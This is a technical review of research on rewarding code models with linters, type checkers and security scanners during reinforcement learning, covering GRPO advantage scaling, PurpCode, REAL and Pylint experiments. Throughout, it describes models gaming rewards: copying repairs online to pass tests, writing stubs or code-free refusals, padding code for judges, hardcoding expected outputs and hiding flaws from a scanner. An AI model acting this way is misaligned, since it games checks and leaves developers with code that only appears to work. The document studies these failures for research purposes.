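Once most rollouts pass the tests, GRPO can greatly exaggerate small differences in quality. Suppose four programs pass every test and have quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. With Pylint's formula, the lower score could come from having two warnings instead of one in a ten-statement program. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three programs and −1.73 for the last. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +0.50 and −1.50.) As before, reducing the quality weight doesn't change these advantages.

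Now suppose there is no quality reward, and three programs pass every test while the fourth fails them all. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore discourages one extra warning as strongly as it discourages a program that doesn't work. If the warning is a false positive or concerns trivial style, the update pushes the policy strongly toward a change that has no benefit.

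The problem can be worse when the two rewards conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to questions about images, explains that the rewards can then cancel out in the sum. The standard deviation comes close to zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages. Stubs could cause this. If two clean stubs and two correct programs with findings are scored with equal weights, all four earn 0.5 and there is no update. But if one of the stubs passes a single test out of 50, its reward rises to 0.51 and it gets an advantage of +1.73, while both working programs get −0.58.

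Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant has to be fairly large to help here. In the example with one extra warning and a quality weight of 0.1, a constant of 0.0001 only changes the last advantage from −1.73 to −1.69. A constant of 0.01 would shrink it to −0.52.

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. Liu and colleagues name Dr.GRPO and the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. With a quality weight of 0.1, the program with the extra warning would then get an advantage of −0.0075, a hundredth of the −0.75 for a program that fails every test while the other three pass. This restores a sensible proportion between the two faults. However, when Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools without the division, it learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the required format. Without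 the division, a minor reward may be too weak for the model to learn from.

Their own method, GDPO, scales each reward separately before adding them up:

`A = w_tests · A_tests + w_quality · A_quality`

Here the training system calculates A_tests and A_quality within the group, as GRPO does, but each from a single reward. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of tasks. In the example with one extra warning, all the test rewards are equal, so A_tests is 0. A_quality is still +0.58 or −1.73, but the weight now affects the sum. With w_quality = 0.1, the last program gets −0.17 before the rescaling, while a program that fails the tests in another group can still get −1.73. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming.

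However, GDPO does not recover the size of the quality difference. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the same A_quality as scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. GDPO also doesn't exclude stubs. In the example with two stubs and two working programs, equal weights give advantages of about +0.02 and −0.02 for the stubs and 0 for the working programs. This removes the large push towards the lucky stub, but training still doesn't favour working programs over stubs. To favour them, the reward must give the tests a larger weight or use them as a gate.

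PPO does not divide by the spread of a group, so the experiments of Yao and colleagues did not have this particular problem.

### Differences between programs that all pass

Gating a quality reward on unit tests is only as reliable as the tests, and a policy can learn to pass them dishonestly. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a model to repair real software projects and monitored it for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online. When the model was trained without the monitor, about 29% of its attempts, averaged across three benchmarks, passed the tests and used a shortcut. When training penalized shortcuts, this fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without one rose from 40% to 61%. If a quality reward had been gated on those tests, a copied repair could have earned it too.

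The tests may also be wrong. The Qwen Team found that tasks the model never solved were especially likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. This makes the main drawback of gating look somewhat smaller, because on some of the tasks where every rollout fails, the policy would have had little to learn from the tests anyway.

Even sound tests miss differences that matter to programmers. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of bug fixes, where a repair of the underlying cause and a workaround that hides the symptoms can both pass every test. A pass-or-fail reward cannot separate them. The Qwen Team considers a reward that also grades passing solutions important for better repairs, but lists it as future work. They also point out that the grades have to vary. If an evaluator gives every solution a low score, reinforcement learning will stall because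 no solution stands out, even if each score is right.

The report does include an attempt at finer grading, for projects that a model writes from scratch. Another model, the evaluator, turns the project description into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives it an overall score. Early versions often only read the code, and they approved programs that looked plausible but didn't work. After several revisions of its instructions, the evaluator picked the candidate that passed the most tests, out of up to four, 67% of the time. This shows that it can partly predict correctness, but it doesn't show whether it can rank programs that are all correct.

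The Qwen Team also compared ways of judging web pages. When the judge worked from source code and fixed screenshots, the policy learned to write increasingly long code to raise its score. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not have this problem. Both judges were language models rather than static analyzers, but the inflated code resembles the padding that can raise a Pylint score.

A static analyzer can provide some of the missing grades. Suppose `count_orders` crashes for one customer, and the policy has to fix it. The policy could hide the crash by catching every exception and returning 0. Robeyns and Aitchison's library reports overly broad exception handlers, so this workaround would lose some of the quality reward. But the policy could also add an `if` statement that returns the expected number for that customer. A linter wouldn't flag this code, so it would score as well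 as a real repair.

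## Whether security-scanner rewards produce safer code

Rewarding a model for clean security-scanner reports usually reduces the number of problems the scanner reports in its code. Whether researchers find that the code is also harder to attack depends on what the scanner can detect and on how they check the result.

### How REAL's detector finds an SQL injection

Suppose the web shop's function also handles empty names. If the request contains no name, the program uses "guest" instead:

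```
 1  name = request.args["name"]
 2  if name == "":
 3      name = "guest"
 4  query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
 5  cursor.execute(query)
```

REAL's detector first converts a program to static single assignment form, in which every assignment creates a new variable:

```
 1  name_1 = request.args["name"]
 2  if name_1 == "":
 3      name_2 = "guest"
 4  name_3 = φ(name_1, name_2)
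 5  query_1 = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name_3 + "'"
 6  cursor.execute(query_1)
```

The symbol φ marks a place where two paths meet. Here it means that `name_3` equals `name_2` if the program went through line 3, and `name_1` otherwise.

Next, the detector marks `name_1` as a source and `cursor.execute` as a sink, and follows the possible execution paths between them. On the path through line 3, the query contains only fixed text. On the other path, the user's text goes from `name_1` to `name_3`, then into `query_1` and the database.

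Finally, the detector checks for sanitization, a step that makes the input harmless. A query parameter would count, and converting the input with `float` might too, since a number can't contain SQL commands. The detector finds neither here, so it reports an injection and the quality reward is 0.

The new variable names prevent some false alarms. If line 3 ran every time, the query would use only `name_2`, and no path would lead from the user's input to the database. An analysis that tracked `name` as a single variable might still flag the program.

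Yao and colleagues still accepted some false alarms to miss fewer flaws. In training, a missed flaw is arguably the more serious error. If the policy generates an unsafe construction that the detector can't analyze, it gets the full quality reward, and each update makes that construction more likely.

The complaint that CodeQL was ineffective on SecCodePLT+ comes without detection rates. CodeQL may have performed poorly there because its predefined sources mainly cover data from the network, while small benchmark programs often receive their data as function arguments or from the keyboard.

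Tracing data from source to sink also works better for some flaws than others. The detector's list of 18 weaknesses includes incorrect authorization, where a program checks a user's rights incorrectly. Detecting this flaw requires knowing who should have access, which the code may not specify. A clean report on SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 of the weaknesses, is therefore harder to interpret than one on SafeSQL, which covers only SQL injection.

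### Fine-tuning, safety tests and the detector

A simpler way to teach secure programming is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models on the safe solutions in their datasets. In another experiment, they kept reinforcement learning but replaced the detector with safety unit tests, which check each program for a particular flaw. Both datasets include such tests for every task.

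As before, each cell gives the percentages of test tasks with a correct program, a clean program, and a program that is both.

| Model | Training | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | fine-tuning on safe solutions | 87 / 51 / 46 | 58 / 87 / 55 |
| 0.5B | reward from unit tests and safety tests | 46 / 34 / 13 | 46 / 82 / 39 |
| 0.5B | reward from unit tests and detector | 59 / 80 / 40 | 76 / 89 / 69 |
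| 3B | fine-tuning on safe solutions | 89 / 51 / 46 | 75 / 92 / 68 |
| 3B | reward from unit tests and safety tests | 65 / 46 / 24 | 82 / 88 / 74 |
| 3B | reward from unit tests and detector | 74 / 85 / 60 | 85 / 100 / 85 |
| 7B | fine-tuning on safe solutions | 87 / 51 / 46 | 81 / 89 / 73 |
| 7B | reward from unit tests and safety tests | 63 / 47 / 32 | 85 / 89 / 76 |
| 7B | reward from unit tests and detector | 76 / 83 / 62 | 86 / 100 / 86 |

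For the 7B model, the detector reward raised the joint pass rate on SecCodePLT+ to 61.6%, compared with 46.3% for fine-tuning, a difference of 25 of 164 tasks. On SafeSQL, the rates were 85.9% and 72.9%, a difference of 11 of 85 tasks. Fine-tuning did better only with the 0.5B model on SecCodePLT+, by ten tasks, which is small enough to be chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a reasonably strong model to start from.

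They also tested SafeCoder and SVEN, two earlier methods that fine-tune models on collections of secure code. With the 7B model, both had joint pass rates below 15% on SecCodePLT+, and on SafeSQL both did worse than the untrained model. But these methods did not use the benchmarks' own training tasks, so fine-tuning on the safe solutions is the fairer comparison.

On SecCodePLT+, 87% to 89% of the programs from models fine-tuned to imitate safe solutions were correct, but the detector found only 51% of the programs clean, regardless of model size. The models may have failed to copy the secure parts of the examples, or the detector, which leans towards false alarms, may flag some of the examples too. Running the detector on the examples would be an easy check. If every finding in the fine-tuned 7B model's correct programs were false, its joint pass rate would be 87%, while the model trained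 with the detector could reach 76% at most. That extreme is unlikely, but the ranking of the two methods depends heavily on the detector being right.

The detector was also a better reward than the safety tests for every model on both datasets. Its advantage was large on SecCodePLT+, where the 7B model's joint pass rate was 62% with the detector and 32% with the safety tests. Safety tests have limited coverage, so a policy can pass them and still leave a related flaw. But the comparison favours the detector, because Yao and colleagues also used it to decide which programs were clean, even for the models trained on safety tests.

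The functional results don't have this problem. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model trained with the detector solved 76% of the tasks, compared with 63% for the one trained with safety tests. On SafeSQL, the difference was a single task.

### Grading with the training tool

The same detector thus supplied the reward and graded the result. Yao and colleagues used separate test tasks, which stopped the models from succeeding by memorising solutions but not from exploiting weaknesses in the detector, since those are the same on every task.

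Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are vulnerable. The detector flags 50 of these and misses 10, so the score, which is the share of programs with no reported flaws, is 50%. After training, the detector flags only 10 programs, and the score rises to 90%. The score would be the same whether the model repaired 40 programs, leaving 20 vulnerable, or rewrote the 40 flaws in a form the detector can't recognize, leaving all 60 vulnerable.

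For SQL injection, a real improvement is more plausible than this worst case. Query parameters are common, easy to write and accepted by the detector, so training puts little pressure on the policy to find anything more elaborate. In the training example that Yao and colleagues show, the model did switch to query parameters. One example can't establish how often this happened, and it isn't evidence about the other 17 weaknesses.

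A better check would run real attacks on the finished programs or at least use a different tool. Both datasets already contain safety tests, so Yao and colleagues could have graded all their models with these as well. The tests would not catch everything, but their errors would at least differ from the detector's.

Some researchers who evaluate models with a scanner do not rely on it alone. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a study of targeted changes to a model's parameters, measures security with 41 CodeQL rules but calls the result a proxy. It adds a benchmark that combines CodeQL with another analyzer, SonarQube, and a manual inspection of 40 programs, some with CodeQL findings and some without. Using a second scanner makes the results depend less on one tool's quirks, although both may miss the same flaw.

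Results have depended on the measure used. In Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques for improving generated code, those aimed at security reduced scanner findings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. Kadam also compared training with the simpler method of sampling several programs and using an analyzer to help pick the best one. With the same computing budget, the trained models were clearly better only on the issue counts of their own analyzers.

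### A small pilot with Bandit

SecureCodeRL, by Sijwali and Saha, provides much weaker evidence. They fine-tuned the open model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct on programming-contest problems, then trained it with PPO on the reward that combines Bandit's findings with partial credit for programs that parse, run and print something.

The partial credit was based on an analysis of how models fail on these problems. In about 60% of the failures the program printed the wrong answer, and in about 25% it printed nothing, often because it computed a value and never displayed it.

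The evaluation used only 20 problems per model:

| Model | Valid Python | Passed at least one test | No Bandit findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 9 of 20 | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| PPO-simple | 3 of 20 | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| PPO-fresh | 5 of 20 | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| PPO-continue | 12 of 20 | 1 | 20 of 20 |

PPO-continue resumed training from PPO-simple and used the partial credit. It wrote the most valid programs, and the other two PPO models did worse than the model they started from. Because PPO-continue also had an extra phase of training, the experiment can't show that partial credit caused the improvement. The one success was a program that passed at least one test, but it may not have solved the problem.

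The average rewards that Sijwali and Saha report are also lower than their formula allows. The fine-tuned model averages 0.40, but it should average at least 0.45. Bandit reported nothing, so every program earned 0.4 for security, and the 45% of programs that were valid should each have earned at least another 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12. The reported averages look more like those of a reward that gives no partial credit.

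The pilot couldn't test the security reward because there were no findings to remove. Sijwali and Saha also used a simple pattern search for suspicious code. It flagged more code in PPO-continue's programs, and they attribute this to longer and more varied output. They call the study a pilot and propose testing on several hundred problems, with more analyzers and comparisons with and without the security term.

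### PurpCode's larger experiment

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained much larger models with Amazon's commercial scanner, CodeGuru. Their University of Illinois team won as a defender in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams built safe coding models and others attacked them.

A separate model used Python programs that CodeGuru had confirmed as vulnerable to write 69,000 programming requests likely to produce similar flaws. These requests avoid the problem in SecureCodeRL's pilot, where the scanner had nothing to report.

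Training had two stages. In the first, the model's instructions included the relevant rules, and it analyzed the security risks in writing before each answer. The researchers kept the answers that passed their checks and fine-tuned the model on them. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on a mix of tasks that tested secure programming, ordinary programming, knowledge of security, and the refusal of malicious requests.

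CodeGuru provided an all-or-nothing reward on the secure programming tasks, counting findings of medium severity or higher. At first, the models discovered that an answer without code is always "secure". The researchers changed the reward to

`reward = 1 if the answer contains code and CodeGuru reports nothing`

`reward = 0.8 if the model refuses and writes no code`

`reward = 0 if CodeGuru reports a vulnerability`

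They kept some reward for refusals because a model should refuse malicious requests, and because they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code. But GRPO's scaling gives a single refusal among vulnerable attempts the same advantage whether its reward is 0.8 or 1.

The new rule can also reward stubs. Unit tests counted toward the reward only on the ordinary programming tasks, so a clean stub written for a secure programming request would still earn 1. The ordinary tasks discourage writing stubs in general, but a policy could learn to write them only for secure programming requests.

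The starting models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers before training, after the first stage and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | How answers are checked | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9 / 68.2 / 76.6 | 64.8 / 68.5 / 80.8 |
| Attacks by rival teams | CodeGuru | 47.9 / 59.1 / 79.3 | 45.8 / 63.2 / 77.6 |
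| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 / 54.7 / 98.4 | 29.2 / 71.4 / 94.8 |
| CWEval (Python tasks) | running tests, and CodeQL | 48.0 / 52.0 / 52.0 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 48.0 |

The first two rows have the same weakness as REAL's results, since CodeGuru both trained and graded the models. The improvement on CodeLMSec is better evidence because a different scanner measured it. The 32B model's CyberSecEval score also rose in all eight programming languages, although the secure programming tasks in training were about Python. In Java, it rose from 48.5% to 83.0%.

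But CodeLMSec doesn't check whether the code works, so a model can score well on it with unusable code. When the researchers applied SafeCoder to the same 14B model, the model scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, but its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%. Liu, Diwan and colleagues attribute much of SafeCoder's apparent security to refusals.

On CWEval, which requires programs to be both functional and secure, the gains nearly disappear. Reinforcement learning did not change the 14B model's score and raised the 32B model's by eight points. All the published scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 tasks, so the eight points would be two tasks. A benchmark this small could easily miss a moderate improvement, but would be unlikely to miss one as large as the scanner-based scores suggest.

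PurpCode's gains don't seem to come from refusals. After training, the 14B model gave a secure answer to 97.3% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 83.9%. Its scores on two ordinary programming benchmarks changed by less than three points. Stubs or incomplete programs on the secure programming tasks could still explain part of the difference between CodeLMSec and CWEval.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from CodeGuru's reward, because the reinforcement learning stage used all the task types together and the researchers did not repeat it without that reward.

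In a comparison on programs by four other models, CodeGuru and CodeQL reported vulnerabilities at similar rates but of different kinds. CodeGuru most often reported weak cryptography and command injection, while CodeQL most often reported variables that the program sets but never uses. Two models could therefore get similar scores from the two scanners for different reasons.

An example from Liu, Diwan and colleagues shows how a plausible finding can mislead training. To ensure that only one copy of itself runs at a time, a program opens a file, locks it and keeps it open. CodeGuru reports the open file as a resource leak, which they call correct. The finding is fair when another copy already holds the lock, because the program then returns without closing the file. But if the program closed the file after getting the lock, it would also release the lock, and a second copy could start. A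 policy that learned to close every file would get a clean report for a program that no longer prevents a second copy from running.

Other training runs use a scanner as one of several signals, so any effect on security is difficult to trace to the scanner. Robeyns and Aitchison include Bandit in their quality score, and SynthFix includes Semgrep. Masud and colleagues report in their survey that rewards for finding vulnerabilities usually come from labelled examples instead, because reliable checks that run the code are often unavailable.

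### Rewards from a learned vulnerability model

A language model can also classify code as vulnerable or not. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a teacher model that identifies the secure parts of a program and classifies whether the whole program is vulnerable. Training rewards the tokens in the secure parts and penalises vulnerable programs.

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge model. They objected to scanners as a source of reward because scanners cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, are slow, and in many cases need complete programs that compile, while training tasks often ask for a single function. PurpCode's developers partly solved the speed problem. Much of the delay came from starting the scanner, so they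 analysed many programs in one batch, and CodeGuru could check thousands in under a minute.

The learned judge also makes many mistakes. Across four collections of labelled code, it found 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. It also had the advantage of being told which type of weakness each task was likely to produce.

Wu and colleagues did not use unit tests in training, because they considered it too expensive to write them for 24,000 tasks. To discourage trivial code, they compared each program with the one that the original model wrote for the same task:

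`reward = format + V + L + V · L · (1 + S)`

V is 2 if the judge classifies the program as secure and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the program is similar in length to the original, and falls to −2 if it is much shorter or longer. S measures how similar the two syntax trees are, from 0 to 1. The format term is 1 for a properly marked code block.

An empty block gets 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, while an insecure program of the right length gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the formula solves the problem of empty files without any tests. It enforces the code's length better than its function. A secure program with S = 0.8 gets 7.6, but a harmless program of the right length that does something else entirely might have S = 0.2 and still get 6.4.

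The trained models mostly still wrote working code. Wu and colleagues averaged the programs' functional scores, counting insecure programs as 0. This average rose by about 10% to 12% in relative terms for their three models. The absolute gains were modest, for example from 32.5 to 35.8 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In a run without the judge's reward, the average was 2.6 points lower than with it.

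The judge used in training did not grade the final programs, so these gains do not come simply from satisfying it. They varied by benchmark. On CyberSecEval, where a language model estimated whether the code worked, the average rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points. On CWEval, which uses unit tests, it rose by 3.9 points for the 3B model and 1.4 for the 7B model, but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama-7B.

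## Whether linter and type-checker rewards produce better code

Linters and type checkers mostly report problems with little bearing on security, such as unused variables, missing annotations and mismatched types. Researchers have claimed that rewarding a model for avoiding these problems makes its code easier to maintain and more likely to work. The two claims need separate evidence, because code can have either quality without the other.

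### An early experiment on unit tests

Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues made an early attempt to reward a model for maintainable code in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024). They trained Codex, an early OpenAI code model, to write unit tests in C#. They collected about 62,000 methods from 82 open-source projects and wrote a small analyzer that checks the syntax tree of each generated test for an assertion (a statement that some expected condition holds) and a call to the method under test. The analyzer also looks for "test smells", such as repeated assertions and `if` statements, which make tests harder to understand.

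Only 83% of the tests Codex wrote had valid syntax, 69% contained an assertion and 63% called the right method. For each property, such as containing an assertion, the reward was −1 for invalid syntax, 0 for a valid test without the property and 1 for a valid test with it. Steenhoek and colleagues trained a second model to predict this reward and used its predictions as the reward in PPO, partly because such a model can also score fragments that an analyzer can't parse.

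When the model was rewarded for assertions, 92.8% of its tests contained one. When it was rewarded for tests without conditional statements or exception handling, the share of tests with either fell to 0.16%. The best model combined two of the rewards, and 99.6% of its tests had valid syntax. It did better than GPT-4 on every property except comments and descriptive names.

These figures show that the model learned what the analyzer checks, but not that the tests became more useful, because the study left compilation, passing and code coverage to future work. For example, a test that only asserts that `true` is true counts as having an assertion but can't find a bug.

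This model also produced trivial output when training started directly from Codex. It wrote empty tests or repeated the same assertions and comments, so Steenhoek and colleagues first fine-tuned it on tests that already had the desired properties. During reinforcement learning, they kept the version that did best on all the properties together, since a model trained on one property could forget the others.

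### Cleaning up bad programs

Robeyns and Aitchison tested the maintainability claim more directly. Each of their generated problems includes a deliberately poor program for the model to improve. One program adds up the priorities of a list of tasks. It opens a log file it never closes, hashes category names for no reason and searches a list where a dictionary would be faster.

Three small models were trained with GRPO. The control versions received rewards for format and correctness, and the other versions also received the quality reward. The table gives average scores on held-out problems.

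| Model | Quality: control | Quality: with quality reward | Correctness: control | Correctness: with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The quality score rose for all three models, with Qwen's rising from 0.766 to 0.878. If every program had either no findings (a score of 1) or a single low-severity finding (a score of 0.5), Qwen's gain would mean that the share of programs with no findings rose from 53% to 76%.

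Robeyns and Aitchison also report that the total reward rose for every model, including OLMo. But the totals for the controls don't fit the published formula. For OLMo's control, the correctness and quality terms alone should give about 0.49, more than the reported total of 0.41. The separate scores are therefore safer to rely on.

Because the same library supplied the reward and measured the quality, Robeyns and Aitchison also checked for reward hacking. They showed human experts pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from each version of Qwen, in random order and without saying which model wrote which. The experts preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval: 72% to 84%).

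The experts' comparison is the best evidence that a linter-based reward can improve code in a way that people recognize. Qwen is unlikely to have raised its score through tricks that made the code visibly worse. But the comparison covered only Qwen, which also had the largest gains in quality and correctness. The experts' only instruction was to choose the higher-quality code, so they may sometimes have preferred a program because it worked. Comparing only pairs in which both programs pass the tests would have separated quality from correctness.

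The published examples show how mixed the changes were. In a program that adds up the cost of a shopping list, the control version imports a module it doesn't use and sets a variable it never reads. The version trained for quality has neither, and is simply better. Another program should multiply a list of numbers, and here the quality-trained model wrote (in shortened form):

```
def solution(numbers: List[int]) -> int:
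    ...
    if abs(result) > MAX_PRODUCT:
        return "Overflow"
```

The control version has no annotations. The new version has them, but it sometimes returns a string where the annotation specifies an integer. A programmer who relied on the annotation could introduce a bug. The new version also imports `math` without using it, so the training didn't remove every problem that the library checks for.

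In a third example, the program has to count how many pairs in a list are out of order. The quality-trained version computes a hash and never uses it. But the control version sorts the list before counting, so it always finds zero. Most programmers would prefer the quality-trained version because of this bug, which is unrelated to linting.

Maintainability is mainly about how easy code is to change, and no one in this experiment had to change the code. A more direct test would ask programmers to add a feature to each version and measure how long they take and how many bugs they introduce.

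### Human ratings of stronger models

Kadam's experiments also included human ratings and gave a less encouraging result. Kadam trained two related Gemma models by reinforcement learning, with a combined reward for correctness, maintainability and security. When the original models wrote one program per task, their code had 26.5 and 28.9 maintainability issues per thousand lines. Sampling four programs and using analyzers to help pick one lowered this to 19.2 and 20.7. With the same sampling and selection, the trained models' code had 12.9 and 14.0.

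Training removed about a third of the issues that remained after selection. But two human raters scored the trained models' code only 0.07 points higher on average, give or take about 0.26, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings from a language model judge also rose only slightly, by 0.03 points for one model and 0.17 for the other.

This doesn't contradict Robeyns and Aitchison's result. Their control was a small model that had received no quality signal and left obvious clutter in its programs. Kadam's comparison used much stronger models, and analyzers had already helped choose the control programs. Choosing between two programs side by side is also more sensitive than rating each one on a five-point scale. Both results could be right if removing the first few findings visibly improves code and removing more makes little difference to a reader.

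### How much of mypy's effect is added annotations?

On APPS+, where mypy supplied the quality reward, Yao and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones, prompting the model to write maintainable code and fine-tuning it on maintainable solutions. Each cell gives the percentages of tasks with a correct program, a program without mypy findings, and a program that is both.

| Method | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
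|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | 19 / 19 / 6 | 49 / 19 / 13 | 56 / 23 / 16 |
| fine-tuning | 23 / 75 / 19 | 46 / 82 / 40 | 53 / 87 / 47 |
| reward from tests and mypy | 31 / 96 / 29 | 55 / 93 / 52 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

Asking for maintainable code had little effect. For the 7B model, reinforcement learning reached a joint pass rate of 62.0%, compared with 46.6% for fine-tuning, a difference of 80 tasks.

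Most of this advantage comes from correctness. Fine-tuning made 87% of the 7B model's programs clean, and reinforcement learning made 92% clean. But fine-tuning lowered the share of correct programs from 59% to 53%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67%. Training on the test reward alone also gave 67%, so the tests probably account for the gain in correctness. The main benefit of using mypy as a reward, compared with imitating clean examples, was that the model learned to satisfy the type checker without getting worse at solving the problems.

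What the model learned from mypy is less clear, because Yao and colleagues don't break down the findings by rule, but the results before training give some indication. The original 7B model solved 306 of the tasks, but only 56 of those programs had no findings. After training, it solved 346, and 322 of those had no findings.

The original model wrote 250 programs that passed every test but had findings. Since they passed, they can't have contained many type errors that crash on ordinary input. Missing annotations also counted as findings, and models often leave them out of short exercises, so much of the improvement probably came from adding annotations.

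Yao and colleagues could settle the question by running mypy on the programs from before and after training. They would switch off the rule that requires annotations and switch on the option to check the bodies of functions without them. If most of the original model's correct programs passed, the training would mainly have taught the model to write annotations.

This would still be an improvement, because annotations show other programmers what types a function expects and help editors and type checkers find mistakes elsewhere in a project. The all-or-nothing reward also favors correct annotations. The function that is annotated as returning an integer but returns "Overflow" would earn no quality reward, because mypy would report the contradiction.

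But the improvement would be much narrower than the word "maintainability" suggests. Yao and colleagues describe maintainable code as also having consistent names and no redundant parts. Mypy doesn't check whether names are consistent, and it detects only some kinds of redundant code. Annotations also matter less in a self-contained exercise than in a large project, where programmers call functions that others wrote.

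### Rewards for finding and repairing lint errors

Some researchers use linters to train models for work on existing code. *MetaLint* (2025) trains a model to find violations of a coding practice, using the linter's report as the answer key. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's reported lines that are right with the share of the linter's lines that the model found. If the linter reports lines 4 and 9 and the model reports lines 4 and 7, the score is 0.5. The training system samples several answers, pairs those whose scores differ enough, and teaches the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

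*BitsAI-Fix* (2025) describes a system that repairs lint errors and trains its model with GRPO. The reward has a format part and a correctness part. The model loses format points for every patch that is malformed or doesn't apply to the file. If the patched code doesn't compile, the correctness part is zero. When the right repair is already known, the system compares the model's patch with it.

Neither reward gives credit for an empty answer when there is something to find or repair. But both train skills other than writing clean code in the first place, so they provide little evidence on whether linter rewards can train a model to do that.

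### Pylint as a substitute for tests

The claim that a linter can make code work more often is more surprising, because a linter has no information about what the program should do. The argument for it is that tests provide no learning signal when every program sampled for a task fails. If a weak model passes a hard task 1% of the time and training samples ten programs per task, only about one group of ten in every ten will contain a program that passes.

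A linter can still rank failed programs. Imagine four programs of ten statements each that fail every test:

| Program | Test reward | Pylint reward | Advantage from Pylint |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't parse | 0 | 0 | −1.52 |
| uses an undefined name (one error) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| has an unused variable (one warning) | 0 | 0.9 | +0.76 |
| clean, but solves the wrong problem | 0 | 1.0 | +1.02 |

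The tests reward all of these programs equally. Pylint's score pushes the policy away from code that can't run or would crash, which is a step towards code that works. Once the code runs without crashing, Pylint offers little guidance, because a clean program gets the same score whether or not it solves the right problem.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the idea on two 7-billion-parameter diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. They trained five versions of each model, each with a different reward. The scores below are percentages on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python exercises) and the harder LiveCodeBench.

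| Training reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| share of unit tests passed | 53.9 / 60.8 / 14.9 | 69.1 / 61.9 / 3.6 |
| code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 / 57.7 / 14.0 | 68.3 / 60.9 / 8.1 |
| code can be parsed | 52.0 / 58.3 / 7.3 | 67.5 / 61.9 / 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 / 61.7 / 15.5 | 70.9 / 61.8 / 4.0 |
| similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 / 60.2 / 13.8 | 70.3 / 62.5 / 7.5 |

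For DiffuCoder, the Pylint reward gave the best result on all three benchmarks, although its lead over the test-based reward was less than one percentage point on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking was the most reliable of the rewards that don't run the code. They use the argument above to explain why it beat the test-based reward.

The effect of task difficulty supports this explanation. The figures in the table match those for training on the hardest part of the dataset, where tests are least informative. When models were trained on medium-difficulty tasks, mixtures of rewards did best on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. When they were trained on easy tasks, similarity to a reference solution was the best single reward for HumanEval.

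### Did Pylint help, or did the tests hurt?

The comparison doesn't include DiffuCoder's score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell directly whether the large gap on HumanEval arose because the Pylint reward raised the model's performance or because the test reward lowered it.

The model trained on the reward for extractable code can roughly stand in for the one Ouyang and colleagues started with. DiffuCoder soon earned that reward almost every time, so most groups then produced no update and the model probably changed little. If its 65.2% on HumanEval is close to the starting score, the Pylint reward raised the score by about two percentage points and the test reward lowered it by eleven.

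The runs with mixed rewards support the same conclusion. Adding the test reward to the reward for extractable code lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 48.0%. A mixture of extractability, syntax, Pylint and tests gave 54.1%, compared with 67.1% for Pylint alone. If the test reward had only failed to provide a signal, adding it should have made little difference.

A better explanation may be that the test reward was rare and noisy. If one program in a group of ten happens to pass a few tests, training makes everything in that program more likely, including the parts that didn't help it pass. Ouyang and colleagues instead think that the easy parts of the mixed rewards, such as format and syntax, dominated the training and raised the total reward without making the code more correct. This could explain why the mixtures did worse than tests alone on LiveCodeBench, but not why adding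 tests to an easy reward would lower the HumanEval score so much.

Another experiment shows that the test reward could be useful when the model had a better chance of passing. Ouyang and colleagues revealed part of the reference solution during training and let the model fill in the rest. With the first half revealed, the model trained on the test reward scored 68.9% on HumanEval, slightly more than the model trained on Pylint without hints. This supports the view that the problem was how rarely the model passed the tests, and suggests that using a linter is only one way to address it.

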